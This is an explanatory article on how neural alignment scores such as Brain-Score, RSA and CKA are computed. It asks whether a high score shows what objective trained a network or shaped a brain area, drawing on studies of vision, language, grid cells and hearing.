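# Can similarity to a neural benchmark reveal what a network was trained to do?

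## What does a neural benchmark measure?

A neural benchmark consists of a fixed set of stimuli (usually pictures), recordings of how a brain responded to them, and a rule for scoring an artificial neural network against those recordings. An artificial neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units, each of which combines the outputs of the layer before it. Researchers show the network the same pictures the animal or person saw, measure the units' activity, and compute how closely it resembles the recorded brain activity. The result is the network's neural alignment score.

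Neuroscientists use these scores to decide which networks make good models of the brain. Many have also used them to infer what a brain area is for. They reason that if networks trained to name objects resemble an area better than other models do, then evolution or learning probably shaped that area for naming objects. One could use the same reasoning to infer a network's training task from its internal activity. Whether either inference works depends on what goes into the score.

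### Objectives, goals and representations

To train a network is to adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit drives another, so that some chosen quantity falls. That quantity is the training objective. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, give a clean illustration, because in most of their experiments they held the architecture and the images constant and changed only the objective. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common design for processing images.) Some of their networks learned to estimate how far an object stood from the camera. The objective was the average squared error over N images:

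L(distance) = (1/N) Σ (estimated distance − true distance)²

Other networks learned to name the object's category, and for these the objective was the cross-entropy:

L(category) = −(1/N) Σ log(probability given to the correct category)

The loss on an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the right category a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The distance network and the category network have the same shape up to the last layer, which has a single output unit in the distance network and 117 in the category network, one for each category.

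A learned goal is what the trained system actually pursues, which can differ from the training objective. Suppose that every boat in the training images floats on water. A network that has learned to detect hulls and a network that has learned to detect water will reach the same low loss, and only an unusual picture, such as a boat on a trailer, will distinguish them. For a network that only labels pictures, "goal" is a loose term for whatever property the output tracks. The distinction matters more for systems that plan or act.

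Both ideas differ from a representation, or internal code, which is the pattern of activity that each input produces in one layer of a network or one area of a brain. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define a representation as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit. Brain recordings fit the same format, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron or, in functional MRI, for each small block of tissue whose blood-oxygen signal serves as an indirect measure of neural activity.

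A similarity measure takes two such matrices, with the same pictures in the same order, and returns one number. The rows therefore match, but the columns don't, because a layer may have many thousands of units and a recording a few hundred neurons, and nothing pairs unit 17 with neuron 17. The measures differ mainly in how they handle this lack of pairing.

### The ventral stream and its recordings

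Most neural benchmarks for vision use the ventral stream, a chain of areas in the primate cortex that runs from the primary visual area V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, activity in IT is selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, scale, pose and background. Many earlier studies found that the ventral stream also carries an object's position and pose, as Xie and colleagues point out, although researchers have traditionally assigned "what" to the ventral stream and "where" to a separate pathway.

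The best-known benchmark platform is Brain-Score, which Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced in a 2018 preprint of the same name. Its first neural data came from two macaque monkeys, each with three electrode arrays, one in V4 and two in IT. Together the arrays recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The monkeys passively viewed 2,560 grayscale images, each shown about 50 times for 100 milliseconds at a time. Every image showed a rendered object from one of eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) against a natural background, at a random position, pose and size. For each site and image, the benchmark uses the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

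The pictures vary in position and pose as well as in category, so encoding any of these could help a network predict the responses. But the experimenters chose the time window because most of the information about object category arrives then, so the window favours category.

### Representational similarity analysis

In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed leaving the unmatched columns out of the comparison and describing each system by how differently it responds to each pair of stimuli. The table of these differences is called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Two RDMs for the same stimuli have the same size whatever the systems consist of, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare the systems by correlating their RDMs.

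A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. It uses four pictures: a face on the left, a face on the right, a car on the left and a car on the right. Network A has three units, network B has two, and the brain area has four recorded neurons.

| Picture | Network A | Brain area | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, left | 5, 1, 1 | 6, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Face, right | 4, 1, 3 | 5, 2, 4, 3 | 6, 2 |
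| Car, left | 1, 5, 0 | 2, 6, 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Car, right | 0, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 3, 1 | 7, 5 |

The first step is to compute the distance between every pair of pictures within one system. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the two faces in network A, the differences are 1, 0 and −2, so the distance is √5, or about 2.2. Four pictures make six pairs, whose distances fill a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). An RDM is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, so one grid can show two of them. Here, the distances for network A are above the diagonal and those for the brain area are below it.

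| | Face, left | Face, right | Car, left | Car, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, left | 0 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Face, right | 3.2 | 0 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Car, left | 5.7 | 5.9 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Car, right | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0 |

The second step is to correlate the six distances from one system with the six from the other. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. There is seldom reason to expect a straight-line relation between distances in a model and distances in noisy brain data. In network A, the two faces are closest together and the two cars are next closest. In the brain area, those two pairs swap places and the other four keep the same order. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35), or about 0.94.

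Network B gives a different result. Its shortest distances, 2.2 and 3.2, lie between a face and a car at the same position, while two faces at different positions are 5.1 apart and two cars 5.4. Its rank correlation with the brain area is 0.03. Yet all three systems carry information about both category and position. RSA picks up which distinctions a system makes large and which it makes small. (Four pictures are of course far too few for a real study. The 2,560 Brain-Score images yield more than three million pairs.)

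Researchers can choose other distances. A common one is 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. It ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit uses this distance in its introduction to the method.

Real recordings also contain noise, so even a perfect model of the brain area would score below a correlation of 1, at a level called the noise ceiling. Nili and colleagues estimate this ceiling from the variation between subjects. Correlating each subject's RDM with the average RDM of all subjects gives an upper bound, and leaving that subject out of the average gives a lower bound. A model that scores below the ceiling misses some structure that a better model could capture. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is low, researchers need better data.

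RSA with Euclidean distances gives exactly the same result when the response patterns are rotated. Suppose one unit in a network responds only to category and another only to position, and each picture is plotted as a point with the two responses as coordinates. Rotating all the points by 45 degrees makes both units respond to a mixture of category and position, but leaves every distance between points unchanged. The geometry therefore doesn't reveal whether a few selective neurons carry a distinction or many neurons share it, as Kriegeskorte and Wei explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021). Correlation distance is unchanged only by some rotations, because it first subtracts each pattern's average over units, which a rotation can alter.

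### Linear predictivity

Brain-Score keeps the columns and fits a linear mapping between them. Schrimpf and colleagues compute this measure, called linear predictivity, as follows.

1. Choose a layer of the network and record its activity for every image.
2. Split the images into a training set and a test set.
3. For each neuron, use the training images to find weights w such that the weighted sum of the layer's activity, Xw, comes close to the recorded responses y.
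4. Apply the same weights to the test images and correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones.
5. Take the median of these correlations over all neurons in the area, and average the medians over several different splits.

The held-out images are essential because a layer often has more units than the experiment has images, and an ordinary regression can then fit any set of training responses exactly, including the noise. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved a more general result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). If a measure is unaffected by invertible linear transformations of a representation, it must give the same score to any two representations that each have at least as many independent dimensions as there are stimuli.

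For the same reason, practitioners regularise the regression, which means limiting how freely it can use the units. Ridge regression, a common method, penalises large weights. Schrimpf and colleagues first compress each layer to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. They then apply partial least squares, a regression that uses a small number of combined features, in this case 25.

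The noise here comes from individual neurons, which respond a little differently each time the same image appears. To estimate the ceiling, Schrimpf and colleagues split the repeated presentations into two halves, correlate the halves across images, and apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), because each half contains only half the data. For example, a correlation of 0.69 between halves becomes 0.82. Their ceilings were 0.892 for V4 and 0.817 for IT. These are probably too high, as they acknowledge, because they describe individual neurons in two particular monkeys, and it may be impossible for one model to match both animals.

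In 2018 Brain-Score reported neural scores and their ceilings separately. The current documentation, Brain-Score's *Benchmarks*, describes scores already divided by the ceilings, so that 1 means a match as good as the data allow. DenseNet-169, the network that predicted IT best in 2018, scored 0.606, and dividing by the ceiling would raise that score to 0.74. Because of this change, scores from different years can differ by more than the networks do.

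Linear predictivity does not change under any linear reweighting of the network's units. Network B's responses, for example, mainly reflect position, but the second unit minus one fifth of the first gives 0.8 and 0.8 for the faces and 2.6 and 3.6 for the cars, which separates the two categories. A regression can find that combination and scale it up to match a category-selective neuron, so network B could predict the brain area well despite an RSA score near zero. In practice the invariance is only approximate, because regularisation favours directions in which the layer's activity already varies a lot. It also applies only to the predicting system, here the network, and not to the recorded brain responses, as Kornblith and colleagues note for linear regression in general.

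### Centered kernel alignment

The third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), appears most often in comparisons of one network with another. Write X and Y for the two matrices of activity, and subtract from each column its average over the stimuli. The linear form that Kornblith and colleagues recommend is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The numerator takes every unit in one system with every unit in the other, multiplies their responses stimulus by stimulus, adds the products up, and squares and sums the results. The denominator brings the whole onto a scale from 0 to 1.

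The formula also shows how CKA is related to RSA. The matrix XXᵀ lists how similar each pair of stimuli is within the first system, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that linear CKA and RSA are mathematically equivalent when the RSA calculation includes suitable centering.

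Like RSA with Euclidean distances, linear CKA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. Stretching one direction of activity more than another, which linear predictivity allows, can change the CKA score because it changes the similarities between stimuli.

In the example with faces and cars, CKA with the brain area is 0.99 for network A and 0.47 for network B. RSA also ranked A above B, with scores of 0.94 and 0.03, but B's score is much higher on CKA. About three quarters of the numerator in B's CKA comes from the similarity of each picture to itself, which is positive in any system. A middling CKA on a handful of stimuli can therefore be very weak evidence that a network resembles the brain area.

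### From many layers to one score

A network has many layers and a benchmark may cover several brain areas, so producing a single score requires choosing which layers to compare with each area and how to combine the results. Schrimpf and colleagues selected layers at several depths of each network by hand, tested how well each layer predicted V4 and IT, and kept the best result for each area. For most networks, the layer matched to IT did not have to come after the layer matched to V4. The overall Brain-Score was the plain average of the V4 score, the IT score and a behavioural score, which measured whether the network found the same images hard that people did. For DenseNet-169, these scores were 0.663, 0.606 and 0.378, with an average of 0.549.

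Xie and colleagues followed the same procedure with somewhat different components. They used the platform's public benchmarks for V1, V2, V4 and IT, tested fifteen layers of ResNet-50, a standard network, kept the best-scoring layer for each area, and averaged the scores across the four areas. They reported results for behaviour separately.

| ResNet-50 | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
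| Trained on 1,000 categories of photographs | 0.250 | 0.324 | 0.590 | 0.557 | 0.430 |
| Trained on 117 categories of rendered objects | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.582 | 0.501 | 0.412 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.212 | 0.108 | 0.387 | 0.246 | 0.238 |

The untrained network in the bottom row reaches more than half the score of the best one, because random layers still preserve much of the information in a picture. Training can therefore affect only part of the range from 0 to 1. Averaging also hides differences between brain areas. The first two networks differ by less than 0.02 overall, but the one trained on photographs predicts IT better by more than 0.05 and V1 worse by more than 0.03.

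Brain-Score now draws on dozens of experimental datasets, according to MIT's *Brain-Score* page, and covers language as well as vision. BBScore, a framework presented in a recent Stanford course, offers 21 metrics. A neural alignment score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure, stimuli, brain areas and layers produced it.

None of these procedures uses the training objective. They start from two tables of activity and would run the same way if nobody knew how the network got its weights. The result describes activity on a particular set of stimuli. Inferring the objective behind a network or a brain from that result requires assuming that different objectives produce different patterns of activity on those stimuli, and that the chosen measure detects the difference. There is already reason to doubt this assumption. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites earlier findings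 that models unlike each other in many respects reach similar scores, and in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, networks trained only to estimate distance scored nearly as high as networks trained to name categories.

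## Why was a high score read as evidence of an objective?

In the early 2010s neuroscientists had good quantitative models of V1 but poor ones of V4 and IT. Many V1 neurons respond to edges, and a researcher can describe those responses with a formula, but nobody had a comparable formula for IT. Goal-driven modelling doesn't require one. A researcher picks a task that the brain area might perform, trains a network on it without using neural data, and then compares the network's activity with recordings. The lecture slides *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System* (Yamins, 2025) describe such a model by four choices: the architecture, the task, the training data and the learning rule.

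In its strongest form, the inference from score to objective goes like this:

1. List the tasks that could plausibly have shaped the brain area.
2. Train a network on each task, with the same architecture, images and learning rule.
3. Score every network against recordings from the area.
4. Conclude that evolution, development or learning optimised the area for something like the winning task.

The argument is persuasive because the network is not trained on brain data, although some measures use such data to fit a linear mapping from the network to neural responses. If the network still predicts the responses of neurons in an animal that never had this training, a shared task would explain the match. But the case for this explanation depends on comparisons with other tasks, and the early studies compared very few.

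### Networks that categorise objects

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014) supplied the best-known evidence. Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 IT sites in two macaques viewing 5,760 images, which were much like Brain-Score's and had the same eight categories of object. They then ran the images through thousands of small convolutional networks with one to three layers and random filter weights. The networks differed in 57 design parameters, such as the number of layers and the size of the image patch that each unit responds to. For each network, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could name the object's category from the top layer, and that layer's linear predictivity for IT, expressed as a percentage of the explainable variance.

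Categorisation performance and IT prediction had a correlation of 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen designs, and 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for better categorisation. Squaring these correlations shows that categorisation performance accounted for about 30% of the variation in IT prediction in the first set and about 61% in the second. No single design parameter accounted for nearly as much. Another search, through 1,876 networks, used the IT recordings as its target, but its best networks predicted IT no better than the best categorisers did.

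The team then built a larger network to extend the trend. They selected its four-layer design using images whose objects, categories and backgrounds differed from those the monkeys saw. The network categorised objects as accurately as a classifier applied to the IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best comparison model.

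The V4 result strengthened the argument because V4 neurons show little preference for particular categories. A hypothetical model given the correct category label for every object explained effectively none of the V4 variance, and it predicted IT significantly less well than the network did. The network's match to the neurons therefore could not be explained only by both sorting objects into the same eight categories. Yamins and colleagues described IT as selected, through evolution or development, for performance on recognition tasks like theirs, and V4 as selected to support IT.

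Yamins and colleagues did not compare recognition with a different kind of task. A network that recognises objects across changes of position and pose may also be good at reporting position and pose. If so, ranking the same networks by how well they locate objects might have produced a similar correlation. Yamins and colleagues also partly credited architecture, arguing that neither a hierarchical design nor good categorisation was enough by itself to produce IT-like responses.

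*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) came closer to comparing objectives. IT responses to animate objects resemble one another more than they resemble responses to inanimate ones, and responses to faces of different species cluster together. IT might be a purely visual area if a model could reproduce these clusters without any information about categories, but if only models trained with category labels could do so, IT would probably also reflect what the objects mean to the animal.

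The study used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 37 model representations with brain responses to 96 colour pictures of isolated objects. The brain data were functional MRI from human inferior temporal (IT) cortex and, for 92 of the pictures, cell recordings from monkey IT. The study correlated representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) using Kendall's τ-A, which is the share of pairs of distances that two RDMs rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For human IT, the noise ceiling lay between 0.26 and 0.48.

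| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, untrained | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| HMAX, a model of the ventral stream, trained without labels | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| HMAX, trained with 884 labelled images | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 27 older models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Deep network trained with 1.2 million labelled images, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| The same deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
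| The deep network's layers plus category classifiers, with fitted weights | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The deep network was AlexNet, the image classifier that had started the surge of interest in deep learning two years earlier. Its later layers matched IT better than any of the older models, but even layer 7 fell just short of the noise ceiling. To close the gap, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte trained linear classifiers to separate animate from inanimate objects, and to separate faces and bodies each from everything else. They then combined the classifiers' outputs with the network's layers, using fitted weights. They trained the classifiers on separate pictures and cross-validated the weights, so the combined score of 0.38 did not come from memorising the test set. But this representation, which fully explained their data, had extra category information built into it.

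The study still could not isolate the effect of labels. AlexNet differed from the other models in depth, size and the number of training images, and it was the only strongly supervised network tested. The HMAX version trained on a few hundred labels matched IT less well than the version trained without labels. A fair test needed a deep network trained on the same million photographs without labels, and good methods for training one were developed several years later.

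### Other objectives catch up

Self-supervised learning derives its training target from the images themselves. In the contrastive version, a program makes altered copies of each photograph by cropping it, rescaling it and shifting its colours. The network learns to give copies of one photograph similar codes and copies of different photographs dissimilar codes. A common form of the loss for one copy is

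L = −log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(z·zₖ/τ) ) ]

where z is the network's code for that copy, z⁺ is its code for another copy of the same photograph, and each zₖ is its code for some other photograph. The dot product z·z⁺ is large when the two codes are similar, and the constant τ controls how heavily the loss penalises near misses. Categories do not appear in the formula. Photographs of two beagles count as different images, just as a beagle and a bus do.

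Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that contrastive networks predicted responses in several ventral areas at least as well as the best label-trained networks. The method also produced brain-like representations from noisy, limited recordings of what children saw. Zhuang and colleagues drew the same kind of conclusion that earlier researchers had drawn from high-scoring networks, proposing contrastive objectives as a possible theory of how primate vision develops.

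In their comparison, label-free networks trained to estimate depth or to add colour to black-and-white photographs predicted the ventral stream less accurately. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found that distance-trained networks scored nearly as high as category-trained ones. But estimating the depth of every point in a scene is a different task from estimating how far away one object is, and the two groups also used different training images. The poor score of one depth network is therefore weak evidence against spatial objectives in general.

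Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, ran a version of the comparison missing in 2014. They trained AlexNet-style networks on the same photographs, some contrastively and some with labels. The contrastive networks were much worse at categorisation. A classifier that assigned each photograph to one of 1,000 categories by its nearest neighbours in the network's code was right 37.3% of the time for contrastive networks, 58.8% for label-trained networks and 3.5% for untrained ones. If the trend that Yamins and colleagues found had held, the label-trained networks should have matched the brain better.

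Konkle and Alvarez fitted each network's units to functional MRI responses and then compared RDMs in three regions along the human ventral stream. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the contrastive network either did better or did not differ significantly from the label-trained one. After correction for the number of comparisons, the label-trained network never did significantly better. This does not show that the two were equal, but the label-trained networks had no clear advantage on average either. In the most anterior region, with pictures of eight objects at five orientations, the contrastive networks accounted for 94% of the explainable variance and the label-trained ones for 87%. With pictures of 72 everyday objects, they accounted for only 32% and 28%, so both left most of that region's structure unexplained.

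Konkle and Alvarez presented their networks as existence proofs that a system can learn a code like this without category labels. This claim is more modest than naming the brain's objective, and the evidence supports it much better. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, extended the claim to the brain areas where category training seemed most natural. Face-selective and scene-selective units in self-supervised networks reproduced most of the known response properties of the brain's face and place areas.

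Architecture also mattered less than expected. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared how well nine network designs predicted the RDM of 62 object images in human IT. Trained networks did better than untrained ones. After the researchers also fitted weights to the networks' features and layers, all nine did about equally well.

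*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) is the largest controlled comparison. It took 224 networks and compared subsets that differed mainly in one property, scoring them with both regression and RSA. Networks trained on different objectives scored nearly the same when their other properties were similar. For example, purely visual contrastive learning did about as well as learning to match pictures with text. The set of training images made the largest and most consistent difference. An earlier comparison from the same group, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (2021), found clear effects of task, with categorisation and self-supervised networks ahead of the rest. Both results can be true if some objectives are worse while several good ones tie. The later study deserves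 more weight on this question because it did more to separate the objective from the training images.

Researchers have continued to name objectives. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to convert a picture into a language model's encoding of its caption, and these networks matched the human visual system better than many leading alternatives. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral* (2025) combined contrastive learning with prediction of relative position. It reported that networks better at the position task generally resembled the brain more, and called this strong evidence that the ventral stream takes part in perceiving location. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* instead emphasises semantics in its title. For the dorsal stream,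 the pathway traditionally associated with "where", *STSBench* reports that Mineault and colleagues compared a network trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate its own motion, and concluded that the brain area is optimised for estimating self-motion.

These conclusions do not all contradict one another, since different areas may do different things and one area may serve several functions. But the same method can produce an implausible answer. Some researchers had suggested that human visual cortex is "language-aligned", because models trained only on text can predict its responses to pictures from written descriptions of them. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2024) found that language models also predict visual responses in macaques. Macaques have no language, so what the models share with macaque visual cortex cannot be an objective of learning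 to use words.

### Next words and grid cells

Studies of language followed a similar course. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. The better a model predicted the next word, the better it predicted the recordings, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. They concluded that prediction plays a fundamental part in shaping how the brain understands language.

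Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, replied that next-word prediction was not the only property that explained which models fit the brain, nor the best one. Their strongest evidence is that, within a single model, the layers whose activity best predicts upcoming words fit the brain worse than other layers do, which would be surprising if prediction were what the model and the brain had in common. They proposed instead that language models fit the brain because learning to predict words gives them many kinds of linguistic information, much of which the brain also uses.

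Correlations across models have another problem. *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* cites findings that the match with the brain also improves with a model's size and depth. Larger models tend to be better at next-word prediction and at much else, so a correlation with any one ability may reflect the others. The comparison within a single model avoids this problem, which makes Antonello and Huth's objection hard to dismiss. But that comparison doesn't rule out prediction as a cause, because the brain could use prediction errors to learn a rich code in which the predictions themselves aren't prominent.

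The dispute over grid cells concerns the opposite inference, from objective to code. A grid cell, in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, fires when an animal reaches any of the places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups reported that units with lattice-like firing patterns appear in networks trained for path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Many readers took this as evidence that grid cells exist because the brain needs to path-integrate.

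In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained many such networks with varied designs. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells, and the result depended heavily on how the target position was encoded. In the networks that did develop them, the output units resembled place cells, which fire when the animal is at one spot. Grid-like units appeared only when these outputs had suitable widths and particular response profiles, such as a suppressed ring around the preferred spot. They argue that the lattices resulted from choices made after the fact rather than from the path-integration objective.

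Sorscher and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that both the successes and the failures agreed with their earlier mathematical theory, which had specified the target profiles and constraints that should produce triangular lattices. This is a good defence against the charge that the results were arbitrary, but it also means accepting that path integration alone does not determine the code. Two networks trained to estimate position can learn different representations because their outputs encode position differently. Any inference from grid cells back to an objective would therefore have to include the output format, which researchers chose partly with the brain's own place cells in mind.

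### Hearing, where the task made a difference

The training task sometimes affects the score. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared nine publicly available audio networks and ten of their own with functional MRI recordings of 28 people listening to 165 natural sounds. They trained separate copies of two architectures to recognise words, speakers, background sounds or musical genres, and one more copy of each architecture on the first three tasks together.

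Every training clip contained a spoken word, a speaker's voice and a background sound, so networks with the same architecture could learn from identical recordings and differ only in whether they had to identify the word, the speaker or the background sound. The training task significantly affected how well the networks predicted brain responses related to speech, music and pitch. Networks trained on several tasks gave the best predictions overall. The main results held for both regression and RSA, and in both groups of listeners.

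Tuckute and colleagues concluded that the demands of behaviour have shaped the auditory cortex, which is a looser claim than saying that a single task shaped it. The success of the multitask networks suggests that looking for one best objective may be the wrong way to study an area that supports several abilities. Training data also affected the scores. Networks that learned to recognise speech in background noise predicted brain responses better than those that learned in quiet. Both sets of networks were trained to recognise words, so a researcher who saw only the difference in scores could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the objective.

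Other work on hearing resembles the history in vision more closely. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* found that speech networks trained without labels matched neural activity at least as well as those trained with them. It used speech and covered the pathway from the auditory nerve to the cortex, while Tuckute and colleagues used many kinds of sound and studied only the cortex. The effect of the task may be easier to detect when the sounds are varied enough to separate responses to speech, music and pitch.

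### From a good match back to an objective

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, formalize the weakness in this kind of reasoning. They address the claim that a model which correlates with the brain does what the brain does, but their analysis applies equally to objectives. Goal-driven modelling starts from the premise that if objective A shaped a brain area, networks trained on A should match that area well. The experiment shows that they do. Concluding from this that A shaped the area is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it.

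The inference would be valid if the converse also held, so that a good match with networks trained on objective A implied that A had shaped the brain. That is hard to believe, because networks trained on different objectives have had the top scores. By the same rule, Konkle and Alvarez's results would show that both category labelling and telling individual pictures apart shaped the ventral stream.

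Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply the rule selectively. If a good match implied that a network sees as people do, then a network that sees differently could not be a good match. It is easy to show that a network sees differently, because altering a picture's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make the network classify a panda as a gibbon. Researchers seldom respond by rejecting the earlier match, and usually conclude that the network needs better training or a better design. That may be sensible, but it means that they don't treat the rule as strictly true.

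A similar inference about architecture has already failed a direct test. In many networks, early layers correspond to V1 and later layers to higher visual areas, which suggested that a good model of these areas needs a hierarchy. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on brain activity from V1 to V4. One network predicted all four areas through a single chain of layers, and another had a separate branch for each area. The branched network predicted the areas accurately without learning a hierarchy, so a good match does not require one.

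The usual reply is that nobody intended a deductive proof. Yamins and colleagues wrote that their results "suggest" that optimisation for performance shaped the cortex, and scientists routinely argue from evidence to the best available explanation. On this view, a good match supports an objective to the extent that the match is more likely under that objective than under its rivals. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio. Guest and Martin partly agree. They do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and they regard wording such as "may" as an improvement, but they insist that a probabilistic argument also needs a justified link between the model and the brain.

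The reply is right about the kind of argument involved, but that kind of argument depends on which rivals were considered. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best explanation on a list may be only the best of a bad lot. In 2014 the rivals to category training were untrained networks, hand-designed image features and small models with little training. Category training did better than these. Later work has confirmed that some kind of training improves the match in IT, but not that the training must involve categories. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that among category-trained networks, Brain-Score results rise with accuracy at naming photographs but level off for the most accurate ones.

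The evidence in vision now better fits a broader explanation, that many objectives that force a network to keep a rich description of natural images lead to a code like the ventral stream's. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the parts of a network's code that best match the human brain are those shared by networks with different tasks, designs and training images. Defenders of goal-driven modelling can appeal to the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. The principle would explain why networks that succeed at a hard task resemble the brain, but if several hard tasks have similar solutions, the resemblance won't identify which of them the brain had to solve.

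Category labelling and contrastive learning may tie because both train a network to represent an object in much the same way when it moves within the frame. In labelling, the object's name stays the same wherever it appears, and in contrastive learning, the altered copies of an image include different crops. The ventral stream's objective might therefore belong to a narrower family of objectives, for which an object's position is mostly variation to ignore. Networks trained to report position or distance provide a sharper test of that possibility, because their task requires them to preserve spatial information.

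## Do spatial and category training give similar codes?

Photographs often come with category labels but seldom with exact measurements of where the objects are. Researchers comparing spatial tasks with categorisation therefore usually had to change the training images along with the task. Xie and colleagues avoided this by rendering 1.3 million images with ThreeDWorld (TDW), a 3D graphics engine. That is roughly as many images as in ImageNet, the standard training collection with 1,000 categories. The rendered images show 548 object models from 117 categories, such as tea kettles and calculators, against varied backgrounds. Because the engine placed every object, the researchers knew its category, position, distance and rotation, and could use the same images to train networks to report any of these.

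Xie and colleagues then trained ResNets on these images to predict an object's category, distance, translation (horizontal and vertical position) or rotation. They also trained networks on combinations of targets. The largest combination had 674 outputs and covered all the spatial latents, the category and the identity of the individual object model.

### Nearly equal scores

The table gives ResNet-50's neural alignment score, averaged over V1, V2, V4 and IT. The last column gives each network's gain over the untrained network as a percentage of the category-trained network's gain.

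| Trained to report | Outputs | Mean score | Rise over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 93% |
| Translation | 2 | 0.405 | 96% |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 95% |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 100% |
| Nothing (untrained) | none | 0.238 | 0% |
| ImageNet category, from photographs | 1,000 | 0.430 | 110% |

Training a network to estimate an object's distance, a single number per image, produced 93% of the improvement that came from training on 117 categories. The category network scored highest of the four trained on rendered images, but it led the distance network by only 0.013. Moving from rendered objects to ImageNet made a bigger difference, 0.018, although that comparison also changes the number of categories.

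The experiment also weakens Yamins and colleagues' argument from the correlation between categorisation performance and IT prediction. Xie and colleagues found that networks that performed better also matched the ventral stream better on every objective they tested, including estimating distance, translation and rotation. Since the correlation appears for all of these tasks, it can't show that one of them is special.

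This applies to spatial tasks as much as to categorisation. In the slides for their conference talk, Xie and colleagues concluded from the correlations that "the ventral stream function is also to estimate spatial latents". Recordings that show position and pose information in IT directly support this conclusion, which may well be true. The correlations add little to the case, because the same kind of evidence had seemed to single out categorisation. The lead author, Yudi Xie, was more cautious in an interview reported in *A visual pathway in the brain may do more than recognize objects* (Trafton, 2025). Xie said that either kind of training gives a ventral-stream-like model under current metrics, and that better metrics might still find differences.

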